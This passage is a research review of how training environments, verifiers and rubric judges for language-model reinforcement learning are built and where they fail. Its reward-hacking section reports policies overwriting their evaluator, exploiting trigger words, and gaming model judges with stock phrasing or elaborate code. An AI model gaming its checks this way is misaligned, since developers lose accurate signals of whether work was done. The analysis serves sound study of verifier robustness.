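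Noronha and colleagues argue that most generators write a request before establishing that the environment contains a way to answer it. Their system plans the solution first. In their main example, a purchasing manager wants to know whether the metal suppliers in his Asia-Pacific region deliver on time. A language model prepares the task in this order:

1. It plans the solution: select the right deliveries from a log, compute the share that arrived on time, look up the required share in a table of policies, and compare the two.
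2. It writes a vague request, which asks whether the vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter", and records every detail that the request leaves out.
3. It adds distractors, such as a policy with an 85 per cent threshold for a different measure, and 8 deliveries that belong to another region after a transfer.
4. It confirms that the policy can still discover every missing detail, and then builds the tables, with 800 deliveries and 200 policies.
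5. It runs the planned calculation on the finished tables. Of 96 relevant deliveries, 78 arrived on time, which is 81.25 per cent against a requirement of 90.

The verifier checks the percentage and the threshold as well as the conclusion, because 81.25 per cent is below both the correct threshold and the misleading 85 per cent, and a policy that used the wrong one would still reach the right conclusion. But the manager asked only whether his suppliers were meeting the threshold, so a short, correct "no" could fail the check.

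Planning ahead ensures that some route leads to the expected answer, but that answer can be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the policy ranks schools by how far they fall short of an 85 per cent target. One school completed 20 of 24 evaluations on time, which is 83.3 per cent, but the table stores 84.6 per cent and the verifier uses that figure. A policy that recalculated the share would report a shortfall of 1.7 points, while the verifier's answer is 0.4. The tolerance is half a point, so the policy would lose marks for a correct calculation.

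### Checks that a model writes

Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build environments, but went back to writing all 400 by hand. The models struggled to write unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably produce valid and varied problems, and verifiers that handle the many forms an answer can take. They were especially poor at finding problems that are much easier to check than to solve.

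*ReSyn* automates the work anyway and relies on filters to remove the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments for each of about 100 topic keywords, and 418 of the roughly 800 passed the filters. *ReSyn* then trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of reward. The first used a program Claude had written to check answers, the second used a reference answer computed by code Claude had written, and the third used a reference answer Claude had reasoned out in words.

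| Source of the reward | Big-Bench Hard (%) | Big-Bench Extra Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Model-written verifier | 75.24 | 14.61 |
| Answer computed by model-written code | 74.94 | 14.24 |
| Answer reasoned out in words | 68.83 | 14.33 |

On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, both versions that used code gained about 9 points, while the version that relied on reasoning gained 3. This suggests that code is more reliable than a model's unaided reasoning. *ReSyn* presents the result as evidence that writing a verifier is more reliable than writing a solution, but the verifiers beat the computed answers by only 0.3 points, less than the margin of about 0.5 that *ReSyn* gives for scores on this benchmark. On the harder benchmark, the three versions are too close to separate.

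The comparison also mixes checking with solving. In *ReSyn*'s illustration, the policy must find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and the verifier finds that path itself and compares the results. An environment could pass *ReSyn*'s filter either by checking answers without a reference or by posing a problem that is easy for a computer but not for a person. A cleaner test would use only problems like Sudoku, where the checker can check an answer without solving the problem.

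### What the filters remove

Every method produces many unusable candidates. Gandhi and colleagues filter theirs in stages. A language model writes tests for the starting state and instructions for building the container, and gets up to three rounds to make the two agree. It then writes tests for the finished task. These must fail in the starting state, because otherwise the policy could succeed by doing nothing. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the researchers drop every task it never solves. This last filter removes roughly half of the candidates and leaves 3,255.

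| System | Candidates | Kept | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReSyn* | about 800 environments | 418 | A model judged them faulty, or their difficulty setting had no clear effect |
| Gandhi and colleagues | not stated | 3,255 tasks, about half | o3 failed all 16 attempts |
| Agent World Model, as run by Noronha and colleagues | 300 tasks | 217 | People found faults in the verifier or environment |
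| Noronha and colleagues, easier settings | 350 tasks | 297 | Three rounds of repair did not fix them |
| Noronha and colleagues, harder settings | 350 tasks | 280 | Three rounds of repair did not fix them |

The shares can't be used to rank the methods, because each filter has its own standard and Noronha and colleagues try to repair tasks before discarding them. Their repairs show that a broken task can easily be mistaken for a difficult one. In the harder settings, 57 per cent of the candidates were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 before repair, but only 39 per cent of the tasks that remained afterwards were. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to about 143 even though the total fell by 70, so some tasks that had looked hard became easy once they were fixed.

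Gandhi and colleagues' filter has the opposite weakness, because it also removes tasks that work and are merely difficult. If o3 solves a task with probability $p$, it fails all 16 attempts with probability

$$(1-p)^{16}.$$

For a task that o3 solves 10 per cent of the time, this is about 19 per cent, and for one it solves 2 per cent of the time, it is 72 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce tasks beyond the ability of the model that filters them. A stronger model would raise the limit but not help a laboratory that wants tasks too hard for its strongest model.

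About half of the surviving tasks were easy enough that o3 solved them in all 16 attempts. The much smaller models that Gandhi and colleagues train can still learn from these tasks, but a policy as strong as o3 would learn almost nothing from them. A task therefore needs to pass the tests for building and solving only once, but the test for teaching has to be repeated as the policy changes. *SETA* (2026), which has released more than 4,500 terminal environments, addresses this by generating new environments of controlled difficulty from existing ones.

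### Why tasks solved half the time teach most

A pass-or-fail score $r$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the average of $r^2$ is also $p$. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Zhang gives this formula. Its slope, $1 - 2p$, is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when $p$ is above it, so the variance peaks at $p = 1/2$.

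A simple case shows why the variance matters for learning. Suppose a single adjustable number $\theta$ controls the policy's pass rate through the usual S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p),$$

so a small change in $\theta$ moves the pass rate most when the policy passes half the time. A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, but the variance still limits how steeply the pass rate can change. If $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a rollout, then the gradient of $p$ is the average of $(r-p)\,s$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

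$$\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2 \le p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2.$$

This is an upper bound, so a model may still learn little from a task with a pass rate of one half, but it can't learn much from a task with a pass rate near 0 or 1 unless $s$ is very large.

GRPO softens the peak because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group where a share $p$ passes, the average size of an advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 at one half, 0.92 at 70 per cent and 0.28 at 2 per cent. The number of attempts also matters, because a group teaches nothing unless its scores differ. With $G$ attempts, the probability of a mixed group is

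$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 15 per cent in 8 attempts and 73 per cent in 64. This may explain why the developers Barber and Denain interviewed accept pass rates far below one half.

Builders use different methods to keep pass rates near the middle. Xu and colleagues choose a target pass rate and adjust the difficulty in proportion to the policy's distance from it. Noronha and colleagues lower the difficulty for skills with a success rate below 30 per cent and raise it for those above 80 per cent. Zeng and colleagues start at the lowest difficulty and add a harder level whenever the policy gets 90 per cent right on the current hardest one, dropping the easiest levels as they go. Their threshold is far from one half, but it only determines when to add a level, and the pass rate should fall again at the new level.

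Zeng and colleagues tested this adjustment on sorting and multiplication. When they fixed the difficulty at a low level, the share of prompts with mixed scores eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When they spread it over a very wide range, some prompts stayed useful but most were too hard. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share of useful prompts highest, and the policy also did better on 50 kinds of problem it had not practised. No single fixed level could have suited every environment, because after 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the policies had reached level 12 on some and were still at level 0 on others.

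### What more environments buy

One environment, such as a program that generates sorting problems, can supply unlimited tasks. To test whether variety also helps, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with otherwise identical settings. As the number of training environments grew, all four models did better on the 50 unseen ones. This is good evidence that variety helps, although the same group wrote the unseen environments, which may resemble the training environments in ways that real work doesn't.

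*ReSyn* held the total at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments they came from. The trained model scored 75.19 per cent on Big-Bench Hard with 400 environments, 69.85 with 100 and 71.20 with 25. Because the score was slightly lower with 100 environments than with 25, which environments were in the smaller samples may have mattered as much as how many there were.

When Xu and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 8 to 2,739, average accuracy rose by roughly six points for their smaller model and two for their larger one, judging by their charts. The number of environments grew more than 300-fold, so each additional one contributed very little by the end. Xu and colleagues still see no sign that the gains have stopped. Over five benchmarks, training on the full collection produced average scores 1.1 to 3.2 points higher than training on either of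 two fixed sets of mathematics problems, but at least one of those sets produced better results on some of the mathematics tests.

Zeng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model in all 400 of their environments, which raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. But the model had already stopped improving on its original data, so any new data might have helped more than further training on the old data.

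In a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained another model on either their environments or DeepMath-103K, a fresh set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher. DeepMath-103K cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 hours of GPU time to build. Zeng and colleagues consider their own approach far cheaper, though they say writing 400 environments took substantial human effort.

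### From generated tasks to tasks people wrote

Improvement on generated tasks matters much less if it doesn't carry over to tasks from another source. Gandhi and colleagues tested three small models on generated terminal tasks held back from training and on TerminalBench 2.0, a terminal benchmark whose tasks people selected and checked.

| Model | Generated tasks, before and after training (%) | TerminalBench 2.0, before and after training (%) |
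|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on example solutions | 42.6 → 59.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 |

All three models improved on both the generated tasks and the benchmark, and their final scores ranked them in the same order on both. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the gains transfer. But the size of a model's gain on the generated tasks was a poor guide to its gain on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B improved most on the generated tasks, by 42.6 points, but least on the benchmark, by 1.2 points, which means it solved about one more of the 89 benchmark tasks than before.

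Part of the gap comes from difficulty. TerminalBench includes tasks in cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, and the models may lack the knowledge to solve them. The length of attempts also contributes, since Gandhi and colleagues trained with at most 16 commands per attempt and tested with up to 64. In 39 per cent of the tasks that the best model never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands. Gandhi and colleagues also suspect that the training tasks contribute, because they resemble programming contests more than the vague requests that people make. Requests that leave more to the model's judgement would be more realistic, but harder to check.

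*ReSyn* reports better transfer, with scores rising from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME contest. Its gains on Big-Bench Hard are weaker evidence because a language model drew many of the topic keywords from sample problems in that benchmark. Training raised the score on Big-Bench Extra Hard to 14.3 per cent, but always giving the most common answer to each kind of problem would score 13.1 per cent.

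Both studies used small models, and larger models may carry over more of what they learn. The results are still a reason to test on tasks from an independent source, even when the generated tasks belong to the same field.

### What a task costs

Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain said that laboratories pay $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare. These figures date from about the start of 2026 and come from calls with nine people and written answers from nine others. They are informed estimates from people in the trade, some of whom sell tasks, not a survey of contracts. The environment costs extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000, which would add $1,000 per task if spread over 300 tasks. A laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four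 to five times as much.

In September 2026, Noronha and colleagues reported generating tasks for $2 to $8 each, compared with their estimate of $500 to $1,000 for an expert's work. This comparison overstates the savings. The lower figure leaves out the time people spent inspecting every task that remained in the main experiment. The estimate for experts assumes only 1 to 1.5 hours per task, which implies a rate of at least $333 an hour.

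Even if generated tasks are cheaper, the price of a task is only part of the cost of using it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The total is then $3,150 with a $750 task from an expert and $2,405 with a $5 generated task, a saving of 24 per cent. To justify choosing the generated task on cost, a model would have to learn at least 76 per cent as much from it as from the expert's task. Laboratories short of experts might accept less, because generation also removes the limit on how many tasks they can get.

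## What training learns from a verifier that makes mistakes

Even if a task is easy to generate, a policy trained on it learns from whatever its verifier rewards, including wrong answers. The false-accept rate $a$ is the share of wrong results that pass, and the false-reject rate $b$ is the share of right results that fail. How much harm these mistakes do depends on how often the policy succeeds and whether it can learn to trigger them.

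### How much of the reward goes to correct work

Suppose the policy really solves a task with probability $p$. An attempt is right and passes with probability $p(1-b)$, and it is wrong and passes with probability $(1-p)a$. The share of rewarded rollouts that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

Suppose a verifier passes $a$ = 2 per cent of wrong attempts and rejects $b$ = 10 per cent of right ones. If the policy solves a task half the time, 10,000 attempts include 5,000 right ones, of which 4,500 pass, and 5,000 wrong ones, of which 100 pass. About 98 per cent of the rewarded rollouts are correct. If the policy solves a task only 2 per cent of the time, 180 of the 200 right attempts pass, but so do 196 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Only about 48 per cent of the rewarded rollouts are then correct, because far more of the attempts are wrong.

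If $b$ stays at 10 per cent, keeping nine in ten rewarded rollouts correct requires a false-accept rate of at most 10 per cent on the easier task and 0.2 per cent on the harder one. On the harder task, removing every false reject would raise the correct share of rewarded rollouts only from 48 to 51 per cent, while halving the false accepts would raise it to 65 per cent. The hardest tasks therefore need the most accurate verifiers, especially ones that almost never pass wrong work.

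With this verifier, even a task that the policy never solves has a pass rate of 2 per cent. Developers accept tasks with pass rates this low, so the task would look learnable even though every reward would go to a wrong attempt. One researcher told Barber and Denain that soundness matters most, meaning that a high reward has to show that the policy solved the task.

Verifiers may also be less accurate on hard tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 49 per cent of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent on the easiest quarter. Its false-accept rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the models it judged became stronger.

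What the policy learns depends on both the share of correct rollouts and whether the rewarded mistakes have something in common. On the harder task above, a correct attempt is still 45 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If the 196 rewarded mistakes are unrelated, training makes each of them slightly more likely but reinforces no consistent error, whereas if they all use the same shortcut, training reinforces it.

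### Errors that depend only on correctness

Let $c$ be 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the verifier's errors depend on nothing else. Right results then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=a+(1-a-b)\,c.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant $a$ and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$, known as Youden's index. When $a+b$ is below 1, right results still score higher on average than wrong ones, though by a smaller margin. When it equals 1, the scores don't indicate which results are right, and above 1, wrong results score higher on average.

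Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO responds to such a signal. Their simplified model sorts answers into good and bad ones, and the success rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy scores. For the example verifier, $J$ is 0.88. The formula implies that its errors slow learning by about 12 per cent on a task the policy solves half the time, and by about 35 per cent on one it solves 2 per cent of the time. As long as $J$ is positive, the success rate still climbs towards 100 per cent, so noise affects how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

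Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores. Accuracy improved when $J$ was positive and declined when it was negative. At $J = 0.3$, the model reached 15.98 per cent if all the errors were false rejects and 14.64 per cent if all were false accepts. Gupta and Joshi give 20.8 per cent for training without noise, so slower learning still produces a worse model when the amount of training is fixed.

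The formula suggests why false accepts slow learning more than false rejects in this experiment. At a success rate of 15 per cent, false accepts make the scores more variable, and learning is about half as fast as with false rejects. Above a success rate of one half, false rejects slow learning more. The result therefore doesn't show that false accepts are always worse for learning, even when $J$ is the same.

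Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 short programming problems and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of rollouts. Inverting results with probability $q$ multiplies the average advantage by $(1-2q)$. At inversion rates of up to 20 per cent, the score on 90 held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the 89 from clean training. It was about 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and fell substantially at 40 per cent and above. The small losses at the lower rates are uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval at the 20 per cent rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

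The pattern of the noise mattered as well as its rate. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the scores of individual rollouts 10 per cent of the time, the best result was 86.4, compared with 89.1 when they inverted whole groups equally often. Random errors in individual scores can scramble the ranking within a group. Only two training runs used individual inversions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

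Some models tolerate much less noise than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, after training without noise, and 72.0 per cent after training with rewards inverted on 40 per cent of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were inverted, although $J$ was still 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts only slower learning.

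Results from Qwen models may make training look more robust to verifier errors than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The reason is disputed, but Qwen may have already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening parts. If a model can get most of the improvement without useful rewards, a small loss under noise is weak evidence of how much noise training can tolerate.

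### Undoing random errors

If the error rates are known, a trainer can reverse their average effect. Subtracting $a$ from the score and dividing by $J$ gives

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b},$$

which is 1 on average for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. When $J$ is small, the division also magnifies the random variation, so the method works worst where the verifier is least informative. GRPO's own normalization would cancel the correction, so the trainer has to apply it afterwards.

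Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a correction of this type and a second that needs only the false-reject rate. They estimated that rate during training by having a small model recheck some rejected answers. Both corrections helped with artificial and real verifier errors, and the second was more stable under heavy noise. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were modest, at 1.2 to 2.8 points according to Gupta and Joshi. Both methods assume that a verifier is equally likely to pass any two wrong answers.

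### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

That assumption fails whenever the verifier reacts to something besides correctness. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the answer, for example on whether a certain word appears. The policy can learn to produce that word, so the error rates change during training.

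Suppose a verifier passes every answer that contains "Certainly" and otherwise makes no mistakes. An answer with the word always earns 1, while any other answer earns 1 only if it is right, so the word has a positive advantage on average and training makes it more common. Once every answer contains it, every score in a group is the same and the policy stops learning. This happens even if only 1 per cent of wrong answers contain the word at the start of training. In that case $a$ is 1 per cent and $J$ is 0.99, and we would expect almost normal training from these values.

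Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly. They added errors to this program's marking, trained two models against each faulty version, and used correct marking to measure how many new sums the models got right.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B, correct (%) | OLMo3-7B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
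| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random false accepts at a rate of 50 per cent lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting any answer that contained "python" destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" had a very different effect, because a model can write that word and still do the sum properly. To use "python", the models wrote a program and made up its output, so the reward reinforced a method that gives wrong answers.

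Across a range of three-word phrases, the damage depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the same faulty verifier did not harm it.

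A verifier that accepts few wrong answers at the start of training can still lead to poor results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it kept pushing the model to err in the same direction.

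Systematic false rejects did much less damage. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, $b$ began near 100 per cent, yet Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and improved at arithmetic. This is safer because, by the share formula, every rewarded rollout is correct when $a$ is zero, whatever the value of $b$. The policy can then gain reward only by finding a form of correct answer that the verifier accepts. False rejects can still prevent learning if they cover an entire subject, because then no answer is rewarded.

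Using the perfect verifier on some of the training steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one in two. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Tests that pass the same wrong program every time

The errors in these experiments were artificial. Real test suites have unplanned gaps, and a wrong program that the tests miss passes every time the policy submits it. Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures the effects of such gaps.

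Zhang trained a small programming model on 250 short tasks, using either their original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of automatically generated tests (about 105 per task). Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when Zhang scored both versions on held-out tasks using the larger test set, the models trained with that set did only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75.

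The false accepts did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang takes this as a sign that the policy kept its existing errors and did not learn to look for gaps in the tests. Unlike the word "Certainly", a subtle bug that passes one set of tests may not help with any other task. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might find something more general to exploit.

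An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set found that only about 48 per cent of these apparent false accepts were wrong. A larger test suite can also contain errors, and treating this one as correct would have roughly doubled the estimate of how much wrong code the original tests rewarded.

Wrong answer keys are another persistent error, and the evidence on them is less reassuring. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work overstated the robustness of training, partly because some answers it treated as wrong were correct. Their own wrong keys came from the trained model's mistakes, so training rewarded errors the model was already inclined to make. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of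 the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. The correction for false rejects failed even when given the true error rates.

These results explain much of the disagreement in the literature. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the errors partly cancelled out over many updates. Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded the same wrong answers every time. Zhang's errors were also persistent, but they rewarded scattered bugs in a minority of attempts. A trainer who knows only the overall error rate can't tell which case applies.

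### Errors in respected tests

Widely used programming tests contain more errors than their reputation suggests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers screened and OpenAI released in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of the 138 problems it had audited, at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required particular implementation details, and others checked for behaviour that was not in the problem description.

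OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them. A faulty test makes failure more likely, so this sample should contain a higher proportion of faulty tests than the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 bad problems, and if the other 362 were all sound, about 16 per cent of the full set would be bad. Even that would be a serious fault in a verifier, because a policy can't earn a reward for a correct solution that the tests reject.

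In July 2026 OpenAI reported faults in about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in the public set of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The audit covered the whole public set, so the figure can't be the result of choosing problems that models fail. OpenAI carried out both audits and sells models that these benchmarks score, so it benefits if some of their failures turn out to be caused by faulty tests. An independent audit of the same tasks would therefore be valuable.

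The tests also pass wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker was allowed repeated attempts at each task. For 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, it found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of programming environments built for training, the figure was at least 25 per cent. These are shares of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch, so they can't be used as values of $a$, which also depends on how often the policy submits such a patch. The tests are also difficult to repair. When a language model wrote extra tests to catch the wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the reference solution.

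A project may not want a patch even if it fixes the reported bug. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of repositories in SWE-bench Verified to review patches written by AI agents. It reported in 2026 that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. They objected to poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program, and sometimes to a failure to fix the problem.

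Whether these patches count as false accepts depends on the task's aim. If it was to correct the reported behaviour, many of them succeeded, and the maintainers were applying a higher standard. If it was to produce code the project could use, the tests had a very high false-accept rate. The agents might have written acceptable code if they had been able to respond to the review, as human contributors normally can. But a policy trained only on the tests gets no reward for the qualities that decided many of the reviews.

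### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A policy in a programming environment might tailor its code to the tested cases, look up the official fix in the repository's later history, or interfere with the tests.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of a training environment. They said a grader takes many rounds of revision to get right, and that preventing reward hacking remains a priority even though models have become better at not exploiting a grader's faults.

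In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the model being trained could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The small model Phi-4-mini ended up doing this in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models a similar opportunity, and only two learned to use it. When they first trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed.

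Protecting the test files does not help if the verifier is a language model, because the policy can influence it through the answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to approve stock openings, more than 94 per cent of its outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues replaced programming tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1, compared with 90.0 with the real tests, but one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 70.4. With the smaller judge, the policy's training reward kept rising while its real score fell. This looks like exploitation, although the researchers didn't identify what the policy had learned to do.

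Researchers at Meta had to fix a verifier of this type in ARE, a platform of simulated apps for training and testing agents that they released in 2025. A language model judged whether the text in an agent's actions matched what the task called for. Early in training, the agent learned to fill that text with elaborate code, which the judge wrongly accepted. The researchers added a check on the text's style, which made explicit a requirement that any human reader would have taken for granted.

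R2E-Gym also has a learned verifier that reads the whole rollout. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes it as useful for choosing among finished attempts. R2E-Gym's developers found that the verifier's judgement depended partly on the style of the agent's reasoning, so persuasive reasoning could make up for a bad patch. They identified this as a bias in selecting solutions but didn't show a policy learning to exploit it.

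Training can also exploit a verifier's preference for style. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement had come from the wording. Rubrics carry the same risk, and mistakes are harder to find in long rollouts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring $a$ and $b$ on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a verifier that was accurate on the early attempts may be wrong about the later ones.

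## Grading work that has no answer key

Developers can't check a summary of a patient's treatment by running automated tests or comparing it with a finished database. To train a model on such tasks, they need another way to score its answers. They usually have a language model, called the judge, grade each answer against a rubric.

### One request and five criteria

Suppose a man is leaving hospital after pneumonia and his daughter asks for a summary of his treatment. His discharge letter includes the name and dose of an antibiotic, instructions to take it for five days, a list of warning signs, a request for a chest X-ray in six weeks, and a note that he takes a blood thinner. A doctor writes five weighted criteria for the summary, and a judge uses them to mark two answers.

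| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the antibiotic and its dose | 5 | met | met |
| Gives the length of the course | 5 | met | met |
| Lists the signs that call for urgent help | 4 | met | met |
| Mentions the follow-up X-ray | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | met |
| **Score** | 20 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the score is

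$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Answer B also tells the man to stop his blood thinner until he finishes the antibiotic. The letter does not say this, and stopping could give him a stroke. None of the five criteria covers his other medicines, so a judge that applies the rubric perfectly still gives B full marks. If these two answers made up a GRPO group, the mean score would be 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.10, so A's advantage would be −1 and B's +1. Training would make both the mention of the X-ray and the dangerous advice more likely.

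The doctor could add a sixth criterion, with a weight of 5, requiring that the answer not change the patient's other medicines. Answer A would then score 21 out of 25 and Answer B would score 20. But somebody has to think of that criterion first, and the next answer might contain a different error that the criteria don't cover, such as a made-up allergy.

### Where the criteria come from

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a model read a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, which worked better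 overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with the single-mark version produced a relative gain of up to 31 per cent over training with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini also marked this test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. This concern hardly applies to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam with an answer key, where the corresponding gain was up to 7 per cent.

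A smaller experiment used HealthBench itself for training, with 1,000 of its prompts held back for the test.

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

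The best rubric added 12 points, but a reference answer alone added almost 8. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference answer, although the difference in the table is 0.3 points. Reference answers are the privileged information that Kim describes, and somebody has to supply them. In this experiment, a model-written rubric helped most by putting a good answer into a form that the judge could apply.

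Removing some of the rubrics' features did not lower the policy's score. It scored 37.2 per cent with the full rubrics, 37.2 without the pitfalls, and 38.8 without the labels that set the weights. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating how the policy will go wrong, and that models do this poorly.

One of their printed examples has a different fault. The prompt asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and the reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid. The model that wrote the rubric nevertheless added an important criterion requiring an explanation of how immulcifiers work. An answer that pointed out that no such substance exists could lose marks under that criterion.

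Experts can write better criteria, but it takes a lot of work. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) employed 141 physicians to build *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. About 42 per cent of the criteria apply to only one case, so the physicians could not reuse them.

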